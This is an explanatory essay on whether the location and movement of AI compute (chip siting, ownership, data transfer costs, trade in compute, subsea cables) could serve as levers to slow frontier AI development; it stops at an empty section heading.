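# Geographic concentration and transport costs of AI compute as a way to slow frontier AI development

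## What would it mean to slow AI through the location and movement of compute?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. Because the most capable models need so much compute, governments and researchers have come to see it as a way to influence AI through public policy. Part of that discussion concerns where the chips are and how much money, time or permission it takes to move chips, data and results from one place to another. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could try to gather chips into fewer sites. It could also make the things that AI development depends on slower, more expensive or harder to get permission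 to move.

Whether AI could be slowed through the location or the movement of compute depends on how developers build and run models, because chips are physical objects but almost everything that passes through them is data, which can be sent over a network.

### Training, inference and networks

A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave running continuously, according to figures in *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would take around 400,000 years to train xAI's Grok 4 model, even if it had enough memory to do so.

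A model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, so anyone with a copy of the list has a copy of the model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Training sets those numbers in a loop. The chips take in a batch of examples, which for a large language model can run to several million words, or a few dozen novels. The model predicts each word from the ones before it, and the software measures the errors. From the errors it computes the gradient: for every weight, a number that gives how steeply the error rises as that weight rises. The update then moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

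new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2, and the developer has chosen a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. A training run repeats this update many thousands of times over weeks or months, with a new batch each time.

One chip would take too long to do all this, so developers split each batch among groups of chips. Each group computes a gradient from its share, and the groups average their gradients so that they all start the next step with identical weights. This exchange, called synchronisation, is why distance matters to training.

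Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. One chatbot query takes less energy than a microwave uses in 10 seconds, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but there are so many queries that the total is very large. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already took up most AI compute, and they cited an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference's share there was 90%.

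A network link's bandwidth (the amount of data it carries per second) and latency (the time a signal takes to arrive) affect both activities. The one-terabyte model crosses a link of 100 gigabits per second in 80 seconds, but takes about 22 hours on a home connection a thousandth as fast. Distance sets a minimum latency that extra bandwidth can't reduce. Signals in a cable travel at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so Epoch AI estimates that they take 12.5 milliseconds to cover the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York. By comparison, a model takes around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer.

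### Manufacture, ownership and location

People who call compute "concentrated" may have any of three facts in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

Concentration is most extreme in manufacturing. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC relies on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest features onto silicon, and three companies make most of the fast memory these chips use.

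Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. The companies that use chips don't always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of theirs.

A policy of siting and transport costs would act on where chips are physically located. The United States also leads by this measure, with an estimated 72% of the compute sold since 2022 (Epoch AI, *AI chips*). But chips located in one country can belong to companies from another. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some built and some only planned. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the investment value. These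 figures are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and could identify no operator for about half of the projects.

The difference matters in law because a state can claim authority over a data centre either because it is on the state's territory or because the operator is one of its companies. If an American cloud company moves chips from Texas to Norway, Norway gains the territorial claim over them and the United States keeps only its claim through the company's nationality. Richardson and colleagues point out that neither claim guarantees control in practice, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

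A country may hold most of the world's chips and still have them scattered over many sites. Consolidation proposals would move chips into fewer, declared sites, which a high national share does not by itself achieve.

### The things that move

Chips are the only bulky item. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 of them in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022. Freight adds little to that price, so only the need for permission, through an export licence or a customs check, could make chips much harder to move. Chips are also rarely moved, because once a company has installed them, they can run for years in the same hall.

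Training data and weights move as files. These can be large, but a developer only needs to send them occasionally, and the sender keeps the original. Deleting a published file at the source does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, which Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem."

The updates that groups of chips exchange during training are a much heavier load because they are sent repeatedly. In the simplest form of training, each update is a gradient with one number for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. For the one-terabyte model on the 100-gigabit link, each exchange would take 80 seconds, which adds up to about three months of waiting over 100,000 steps. Engineers have faster links and ways to send less data, but these delays are why they have preferred to keep the chips of one training run close together.

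Distance does little to restrict sending a model's answers to users. A thousand words of text take up a few kilobytes, and sending them from Texas to New York adds about 0.1% to the time the model takes to write them. A government could still charge for this traffic or block it at a border.

### Cost, delay and the power to stop

Restrictions on where compute is located or how it moves could make AI development more expensive, delay it, or make it easier to observe and stop. A single restriction may have one or more of these effects.

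A law that capped the size of any one site could raise the cost of compute. Epoch AI suggests that a single 5-gigawatt data centre might be cheaper to build than five of 1 gigawatt each, partly because the builder needs regulatory approval in only one place. But a rich developer might simply pay the extra cost. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown, so if compute became 10% more expensive and they bought the same amount, their total spending would rise by only 5% or 6%. The additional approvals might also take longer, and that delay would have to be measured separately, in months.

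Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", in which a public authority would buy most or all of the newest chips and decide when to release them. The reserve would mainly cause delay. In one of their illustrations, the authority releases half of what buyers ordered and holds the rest for at least six months. They expect that chip prices would probably rise as well. The reserve would not affect chips already in use, and it would affect improvements in algorithms only indirectly, so it would slow the growth of AI capabilities without reversing it.

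Tracing is an example of observation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system to follow compute from the sourcing of manufacturing equipment, through the production and movement of chips, to their final users. Tracing does not slow development by itself, because a developer whose chips are all registered can train as fast as before until an authority with the legal power and the will to act orders a halt. The register affects whether that order could be enforced quickly and against the right people.

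These effects can also conflict. Export controls make chips harder to obtain, but they also give buyers who cannot get them legally a strong incentive to get them secretly and keep them hidden. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100. That would be roughly a third of the country's compute.

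### Why compute attracted policy attention

The idea that governments could influence AI through its hardware predates the present boom. Sastry and colleagues credit T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to draw attention to it. Their paper, by 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, gave the idea its best-known form. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers make it. Some of these four properties depend on location more than others.

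Geographic concentration matters most for detectability. Large-scale AI needs buildings that draw very large amounts of power, and their cooling equipment has to sit outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database that tracks construction using these images and building permits. In late 2025, the 13 large US sites in the database accounted for about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world total. The same chips would be far harder to detect if they were spread across several hundred ordinary buildings. Even at a conspicuous site, a photograph of the cooling equipment does not reveal what the chips inside are computing, or for whom.

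A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever possesses a chip can do this, as a last resort by unplugging it, but nobody can keep others from using a published algorithm. Location matters indirectly, because a government can compel someone to disconnect a chip only if it has authority over the territory where the chip is located or over the chip's operator.

Compute can be measured in much the same way anywhere, because inspectors can count chips and a given chip performs the same number of operations per second in Texas as in Norway. Regulators have nevertheless included location in their measurements. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, equal to roughly 100,000 H100s, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The definition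 covered only clusters in a single data centre, so an owner who split the same chips between two distant sites could have fallen outside it.

AI chip manufacturing depends on a small number of suppliers, and this would remain true even if developers spread the finished chips over the whole world. Compute policy has so far drawn much of its practical force from this concentration, because a government with influence over TSMC or ASML can restrict supply without inspecting data centres.

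Later writers still start from the same four properties. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts them and adds that they can serve different political aims, since a cloud provider that can enforce a state's export controls could, under different rules, police the fair use of a shared public resource. Sastry and colleagues were cautious about using compute to set the pace of AI, which they called a sweeping power of a kind that society rarely entrusts to policymakers. They also disagreed among themselves about which of their paper's measures, if any, would be desirable.

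They also wrote that governing compute is most effective when a given level of capability takes a great deal of compute, compute is expensive, and using a great deal of it requires a large data centre. The last condition ties the argument to geography. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing rules are still based on the assumption that a model gains its abilities during one long, expensive and geographically concentrated computation. Sastry and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that the need for large data centres might weaken. If developers learned to train with much less communication between chips, they could divide a run among several smaller sites, each harder to find and harder to tell apart from an ordinary data centre.

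## Where is AI compute, and why is it there?

Nobody publishes a full census of AI chips, so researchers estimate their locations from customs records, company announcements, building permits and satellite photographs. The estimates agree fairly well about the United States but much less about China.

### Countries

The newest estimate, from October 2026, puts 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States. Epoch AI based it on shipments, combining customs records with data on domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share at about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself. Customs records miss some onward movement. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

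*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, found through company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources. Each had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. The dataset captures only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so these shares could be far off if owners in one country publicise their machines more than owners elsewhere, although Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative.

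*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States had 67% of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data-centre capacity in 2024. The study listed 9,946 data centres of all kinds, but published records rarely specify which ones are for AI. It therefore used sites with direct public evidence, such as AI hardware, to train a statistical model that identifies similar facilities by their power capacity, cooling and density of equipment. The study projects that in 2030 the United States, China and the United Kingdom will together have 81% of capacity, and that ten countries will have 93%. These projections include sites that are still under construction or only planned.

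These methods have different weaknesses but all put the American share between 67% and 75%, so that range is fairly reliable. Estimates of the Chinese share range from 5%, in the projection for 2030, to 15%. Secrecy probably explains some of this spread. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and it left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information about projects up to 2030. The projection by Xie and colleagues also depends on announced plans, so its 5% for China is probably too low.

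Within the United States, no state has most of the capacity. In 2024, Texas had 1.9 of the country's 9.2 gigawatts and Virginia had 1.8. If the announced projects go ahead, Texas will have about a third of the national total by 2030.

### Owners and users

The five big US owners, led by Google, increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share located in the US is similar, but only by coincidence. The five companies keep some of their chips abroad, and American data centres also house other firms' chips, including those of the cloud company CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, the AI business that SpaceX took over from Elon Musk's xAI.

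Epoch AI estimates chip ownership by starting with chip makers' revenue and dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports. Chips that a developer rents are counted as the cloud company's. By this estimate, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, about half the share located in China according to the customs-based estimate. Smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out, may explain much of the difference.

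The location and ownership of chips don't show who is using them, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for five leading developers. Others still use much of the world's compute, but the leaders' share may be growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

Three developers use Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Anthropic also uses other sites. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's data listed it as a user of six sites, whose chips belonged to three different companies. An order to shut down Colossus 2 would therefore interrupt the work of three developers but might not stop any of them. An order addressed to Anthropic would affect part of the work at several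 sites and leave the other tenants running.

Cross-border renting also complicates the national figures. US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, with some restrictions on the customer and the purpose. Epoch AI excludes this compute from its smuggling estimates, and the ownership figures exclude it from China's share. A Chinese developer could therefore have much more compute than any count of chips in China would suggest, and it is often impossible to tell from public data whether one does. For example, Epoch AI estimated that DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. A count by country includes these chips in Malaysia's total, but Epoch AI's data did not include the names of their owner or any users.

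### Single sites

The best public data on individual sites come from Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers build it. They usually learn of a site from a company announcement, a news report, another database or a social media post, and then study satellite images of it and any permits they can find. AI data centres have rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. The researchers count the cooling units and estimate from their size and type how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity gives an estimate of the power available to the computing equipment (the "IT power"):

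IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The researchers divide the IT power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment draw to get the number of chips, then convert that number into H100-equivalents. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Other estimates are less accurate. An estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

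The table gives Epoch AI's latest figures for the five sites with the most compute. It also includes one of Huawei's large Chinese sites, with figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is a calculation that assumes a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Known users | H100-equivalents | IT power (megawatts) | Approximate share of world stock |
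|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 3.7% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 | 2.5% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 | 2.0% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 1.9% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 1.9% |
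| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | Not listed | 81,000 | 170 | 0.2% |

The world total is the least certain number here. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, used 20.2 million H100-equivalents for all the chips sold through 2025. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of that compute must have been sold that year. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly sales of compute have been growing about 2.5 times a year. If that growth continues, the total will be a little over 40 million by the autumn of 2026.

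The site data allow a rough check. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, the 15.7 gigawatts across all 99 sites in the database would support about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, which would put the world total at about 37 million. But the 90% confidence interval for that coverage runs from 30% to 79%, so Colossus 2's share of the world total could range from under 3% to almost 7%.

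In late 2025 the largest site had about 2% of the world's AI compute. Fairwater Atlanta was the largest in mid-October, with 370,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.8% of all the compute sold by the end of the year. By late December New Carlisle had overtaken it with 470,000, or 2.3%. Compute has since become somewhat more concentrated in individual buildings. The compute at the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, a little faster than sales of new compute, which double about every nine months.

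AI compute could become more concentrated if developers finish the campuses they have announced. In the 2030 projection by Xie and colleagues, the four largest campuses have 10.1 of the world's 48.5 gigawatts, or about a fifth. The projection includes projects that may never reach their planned size. Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely. It expects the largest of these sites to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

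Closing the five largest sites would currently remove only about 12% of the world's AI compute. The industry could also replace the chips quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than Colossus 2 contains. Finding buildings with enough power for the replacements would take longer.

The 99 sites in the database together hold less than half of the world's AI compute, whereas a single American law could reach about 72% of it, and rules binding five companies could reach about 71%. A government would therefore reach much more compute by using its authority over territory or companies than by targeting a few sites. A policy of consolidation, which depends on having few sites, would first have to move a very large number of chips. The biggest sites still matter more than their share of the total suggests, because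 they make it easier to train larger models and because one developer may have a large part of its own compute at one of them.

A government would also have to find the data centres. Epoch AI's database, built mostly from public documents and commercial satellite images, covered about 15% of the world's compute when it launched in late 2025, 26% in March 2026 and 44% in September. The rest may be harder to find. Sites under 100 megawatts get less news coverage and are harder to spot, but together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, yet it has no obvious cooling fans on the outside. Some places don't put permits online. A government could demand records that outside researchers can't see, but only from companies within its reach.

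### Why compute bunches

The chips in one training run exchange so much data that developers prefer to keep them close together. This explains why companies build campuses of a gigawatt or more, but not why so many of those campuses are in the United States.

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed the locations where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023, and interviewed ten experts about the pattern. China had 27 such locations and the United States had 22. But Nvidia's H100, then the most powerful chip for training, was available at only nine locations worldwide, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The researchers recorded which types of chip each location offered, but not how many chips it had.

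US export controls explain why China had no H100s on offer, but not why most other countries also had older chips. New chips may have reached the American market first, with other countries due to get them later. Alternatively, the early American lead may have sustained itself. The first large group of companies and researchers training big models was in the United States, so cloud companies put their best chips there. Developers elsewhere could then send their training work to America with little loss of performance, so cloud companies had less reason to build near them. The second explanation fits the later figures better, because the American share was still around 70% three years later.

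Skilled people helped draw the first chips to the United States, though they can now use chips located almost anywhere. But construction workers have to be at the site, and Epoch AI names the local labour market as one reason costs vary from place to place.

Laws can affect where companies put compute. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that some European organisations needed to train large models on data that could not leave Europe, which gives cloud companies a reason to install chips there. Tax breaks and permits influence which site companies choose when several are otherwise equally suitable.

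Within a country, electricity is probably the strongest influence on where data centres are built. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to analyse company reports, policy documents and news coverage from 2015 to 2025. They found that companies used to spread their data centres out to be near users, while the new AI sites cluster where there is plentiful power, a mature grid, good fibre-optic connections, a cool climate and favourable policy. Their evidence is indirect, because these documents record the reasons companies give in public. For example, the study emphasises renewable energy, but according to Xie and colleagues, natural gas supplied almost all of the electricity that American AI sites generated for themselves in 2024.

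The size of the local power system also matters. Chen and colleagues project that by 2030 data centres in Ireland will need almost half as much electricity as the country can generate. In Texas the figure is below 10%, which leaves far more room to build.

A gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking and $12 billion on land, buildings and utility works. Few companies can spend that much, which helps to explain why five of them own most of the world's compute. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that even these five were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. About a third of the money goes into things that can't be moved. An owner could in principle ship the rest elsewhere, but the chips would stand idle on the way.

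Companies now choose sites partly for how quickly they can build there, since they earn nothing from chips until the chips run. The largest AI data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, but Xie and colleagues note that a company can install gas turbines within weeks. They project that on-site generation will supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. This favours places with gas and quick permits over places that only have a good grid.

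According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, builders began clearing land beside an existing building in Memphis at the end of February 2025, and the site had about 278,000 H100-equivalents running by 19 October, less than eight months later. The company put the gas turbines that power the site just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner.

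## How does moving digital goods differ from moving physical ones?

A developer with too few chips at home can import more, or use chips abroad by sending data and receiving results over a network. Only the imported chips incur freight and customs costs. Economists have a standard account of how such costs shape trade, and since the early 2000s they have tested how much of it holds for things people buy or use online.

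### Distance in trade economics

The simplest way to model transport is the iceberg cost, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in the 1950s. It assumes that part of the cargo melts on the way, so the model doesn't need to include ships or ports. If a seller has to send 125 tonnes for 100 to arrive, the iceberg cost is 1.25, and a good that sells for $100 at the factory costs $125 at its destination. The melted cargo represents everything that adds to the price along the way, including freight, insurance, tariffs, paperwork and interest on goods in transit.

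The gravity equation connects these costs to the amount of trade. As in Newton's law, the flow between two countries grows with their size and shrinks with the distance between them. Lendle, Olarreaga and colleagues (2013), in *There Goes Gravity*, use a version that amounts to this:

imports = (importer's income × exporter's income ÷ world income) × (relative trade cost)^ε

The relative trade cost is the iceberg cost between the two countries, divided by an index of how costly trade is for each country in general. The exponent ε is negative, and its size measures how readily buyers switch suppliers when costs rise.

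Suppose the importer's income is $2 trillion, the exporter's is $1 trillion and the world's is $100 trillion. With a relative trade cost of 1, imports are $20 billion. If the relative cost is 1.25 and ε is −4, a common estimate, imports fall by 59%, to about $8.2 billion ($20 billion × 1.25^−4).

When a barrier reduces trade between two countries, most of the lost trade moves elsewhere, because the importer buys more from other countries or from its own firms. The barrier can therefore greatly reduce trade between the two countries but only slightly reduce how much the importer ends up with. If costs rose in the same proportion for every supplier, including domestic ones, everyone would pay more, but the pattern of trade would stay the same because relative costs would not change.

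Researchers can seldom observe trade costs directly, so they usually estimate them from distance and factors such as shared borders, languages and trade agreements. For ordinary goods, doubling the distance roughly halves trade. Cheaper shipping and telephones have not weakened this relationship. A review of about 1,000 gravity equations, which Lendle and colleagues cite, found that the effect of distance had risen slightly since 1950.

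### Goods made of data

*Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019) surveys two decades of research on what changes when information is digital. It argues that existing economic theory can explain these changes by focusing on five costs that digital technology lowers: searching, copying, transporting, tracking and verifying. Copying a file costs nothing, so digital goods are often non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Sending the file costs almost nothing, however far away the recipient is. The iceberg model of transport costs, in which part of a shipment is lost on the way, doesn't describe this well, because the whole file arrives and the sender still has it.

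Distance still affects some online activity, even where transport is free, although some writers in the 1990s predicted that the internet would bring about the "death of distance". *Does the internet defy the law of gravity?* (Blum and Goldfarb, 2006) examined which foreign websites about 2,600 American internet users visited. A visit has no shipping cost, yet the Americans were more likely to visit sites from nearby countries, even after accounting for language, income and immigration. This pattern held only for products that depend on taste, such as music and games. For other products, distance had no statistically significant effect. Goldfarb and Tucker interpret distance here as a proxy for culture, since nearby countries tend to have similar tastes.

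Taste matters little when renting chips, so this result gives no reason to expect customers to prefer nearby compute. They may still prefer a supplier they trust, or one in a country whose courts they can use. The eBay study by Lendle and colleagues is more informative about trust, because eBay sellers still have to ship parcels, while the website changes how buyers find and judge distant sellers.

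The researchers had eBay's records of trade among 61 countries, which they averaged over 2004 to 2007. They matched 40 eBay categories to the same goods in ordinary trade statistics, and dropped auctions and sales by private individuals, which left 15% of eBay's cross-border trade. The effect of distance was 65% smaller on eBay than offline. If doubling the distance halves ordinary trade, it would cut eBay trade by only about 22%. Another statistical method put the difference at around 45%, so its size is less certain than its direction. (eBay supplied funding as well as data.)

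Shipping charges on eBay were unrelated to distance, and controlling for them barely changed the result. Distance also mattered less for sellers with eBay's top rating. In the 2016 version of *There Goes Gravity*, the difference in distance's effect between eBay and ordinary trade was larger when the two countries spoke different languages and when the exporting country was more corrupt. These results suggest that much of the effect economists had attributed to distance came from the difficulty of dealing with strangers.

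Governments can also restrict the movement of digital goods. Goldfarb and Tucker give the example of China, which blocked Wikipedia in October 2005. Copyright law partly restores the ability to exclude people from goods that anyone could otherwise copy for free, and stricter enforcement appears to raise the copyright holder's revenue. But a law that covers only the physical version of an activity encourages people to move it online. For instance, online advertising becomes more effective and more expensive where local rules prohibit similar offline advertising. Similarly, export controls restrict shipments of chips to China but generally let Chinese customers rent chips located elsewhere.

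### A model, a dataset and a rack

The cost of a one-time shipment differs widely among a model with a trillion weights (one terabyte), a training dataset of 120 terabytes (enough for about 20 trillion English words), and a rack of 72 AI chips worth $3 million.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) carries the one-terabyte model in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. At 100 Gbps, the 120-terabyte dataset takes 9,600 seconds, about 2.7 hours. Real transfers rarely use a link's full speed, but even at half speed the dataset arrives the same day. Companies with their own network connections pay almost nothing extra for either transfer. Large cloud companies typically list a price of around 9 cents per gigabyte for sending data out, before volume discounts.

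The rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes. Flying it from East Asia to North America would cost about $7,000, assuming a plausible round rate of $5 per kilogram. The flight takes half a day, but with packing, customs and trucking at both ends, the whole journey takes several days.

The table shows the costs as shares of the data's value. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report on digital development, cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so the table uses $100 million for the model. The $10 million for the dataset is only an assumption, since developers rarely sell such collections whole.

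| Shipment | Assumed value | Time in transit | Transport cost | Cost as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 1 terabyte at 10 Gbps | $100 million | 13 minutes | $90 | 0.00009% |
| Dataset, 120 terabytes at 100 Gbps | $10 million | 2.7 hours | $10,800 | 0.1% |
| Rack of 72 chips by air | $3 million | Several days | $7,000 | 0.2% |

Air freight adds about 0.2% to the rack's value, an iceberg cost of about 1.002. If the crate weighed two tonnes and the airline charged $20 per kilogram, freight would still be only 1.3% of the rack's value. No realistic change in freight rates would slow AI development. A 10% tariff on the rack would be $300,000, more than 40 times the air freight in the 0.2% estimate.

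The larger difference between the rack and the model is that the model can be copied after it is sent. A company that wants its model at ten foreign sites can send it abroad once and copy it there, so a charge at the border would apply only to the first copy. To put ten racks abroad, the company has to pay for ten shipments, and each rack it sends leaves one fewer at home.

It would also be hard to set the charge at a useful level. For transport to cost the same share of the model's value as it does of the rack's, the price would have to rise from 9 cents to about $230 per gigabyte. At that rate, a five-gigabyte film would cost more than $1,000 to download. A government would therefore have to charge for weights but not films, which is difficult because encryption hides a file's contents from anyone who only handles the traffic. The developer could also reduce the bill by storing each weight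 with fewer bits.

### Trade in compute itself

Only a few countries sell much compute abroad, even though data is cheap to move and customers might be expected to send their work to wherever electricity is cheapest. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders", but estimates that the United States has 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, China and Germany about 6% each, and all other countries together 1%. These trade figures are doubtful, though. Recorded US exports of cloud and data storage services were $8.3 billion in 2023, only 4% of the revenue of the three largest cloud companies.

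In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) asks whether developing countries with cheap energy could enter this market. He models trade in compute among 85 countries. The model is based on comparative advantage, in which countries export what they can produce relatively cheaply, but it limits how much capacity each country can supply.

Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a model that treats training and inference differently. A customer can buy training from any country without a penalty for distance, while inference carries a cost for latency. Prices also include a "sovereignty premium" that depends on the pair of countries, so a French buyer might face one premium for compute in Canada and another in Kazakhstan. The model estimates production costs and these frictions from electricity prices, construction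 costs, temperatures, measured network delays between countries and indicators of the rule of law. Some inputs are rougher, such as a score for each country's grid quality that rests partly on Lokshin's own judgement.

Several developing countries rank among the cheapest producers, even without subsidies. But the cost of producing compute differs by only 12% to 20% across countries, because most of it is hardware, which costs about the same everywhere. If hardware accounts for $80 of every $100 of compute and electricity for $10, a country with half-price electricity can offer the same compute for $95. Foreign buyers who would pay 6% more to avoid that country's courts, regulators or political risks would still choose the $100 compute.

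In Lokshin's model, distrust between producers in developing countries and buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all potential exports. The published paper lists what producers would need to overcome it, including data rules that courts enforce, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and good political relations with the buyers. The real pattern resembles the model's predictions, but it could also have other causes, such as the early start of American cloud companies and the export controls that have kept the newest chips out of some countries.

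The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, built a financial model of AI data centres and also found that differences in land and labour costs between countries have little effect on a project's economics, because computing equipment costs much the same worldwide. Only very large subsidies would change the outcome. In its model, moderate tariffs on chip servers would cost a US facility about a third as much as a one-year delay.

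Compute is easy to divert because its cost differs little between countries. If one country imposed a tax or rule that raised the cost of compute there by 20%, most or all of the advantage of locating there would disappear, and companies could build elsewhere for little more than they paid before. The policy would move compute to other countries and might hardly reduce the total. The United States is a partial exception, because so much of the industry and its customers are already there, and the Lokshin paper's emphasis on trust implies that buyers would not regard every other country as a substitute. If a group of countries that trusted one another applied the same rule, companies would have fewer acceptable places to build.

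### Cables between continents

More than 99% of international data traffic travels through fibre-optic cables on the seabed, according to *International Trade in Data on the Subsea Internet Cable Network* (Jeon and Rysman, 2025). Between 2002 and 2020, the bandwidth in use between world regions grew about a thousandfold, while trade in goods between them grew less than threefold.

Jeon and Rysman wanted to know how much the cables affect this traffic. They had yearly figures for the bandwidth used between seven regions, but those figures don't show where data comes from or where it ends up. For example, no major cable linked Europe and South America in 2020, so data between them travelled through North America and was counted under two other pairs of regions. Jeon and Rysman therefore built a gravity-style model in which the data that two countries exchange depends on their populations, their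 incomes and the quality of the cable routes between them, and internet routers divide the traffic among those routes. They chose the model's parameters so that its totals matched the observed ones.

They estimate that 1% more capacity on every direct route would increase the world's interregional data flows by 0.37%, while 1% more on all routes, including indirect ones, would increase them by 0.57%. Flows respond most where there are few cables. Their estimates also imply that a route twice as long as an otherwise identical one carries only about 28% as much traffic.

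The cables also make data flows more concentrated than they would otherwise be. Demand has been spreading to more parts of the world, but companies have kept laying cables along the busiest routes. When Jeon and Rysman combined the 2020 cable network with the other conditions of 2012, data flows were 19.8% more concentrated than they actually were in 2012. With the 2012 cables and the other conditions of 2020, they were 7.3% less concentrated than in 2012.

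If the same relationship held for larger changes, a 10% cut in the capacity of all routes would reduce data flows by a little under 6%, which would probably have little effect on AI developers. The estimates describe all internet traffic up to 2020, most of it worth far less per gigabyte than a model's weights, so developers could outbid other users for the remaining capacity. They also need little capacity for occasional transfers. The 21 cables between North America and Europe had a combined potential capacity of 1,118 terabits per second in 2020, enough to carry the one-terabyte model in about 7 milliseconds. To restrict such transfers through the cables, a government would have to cut off a country almost completely, including its banks and hospitals.

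### Exit fees and duties

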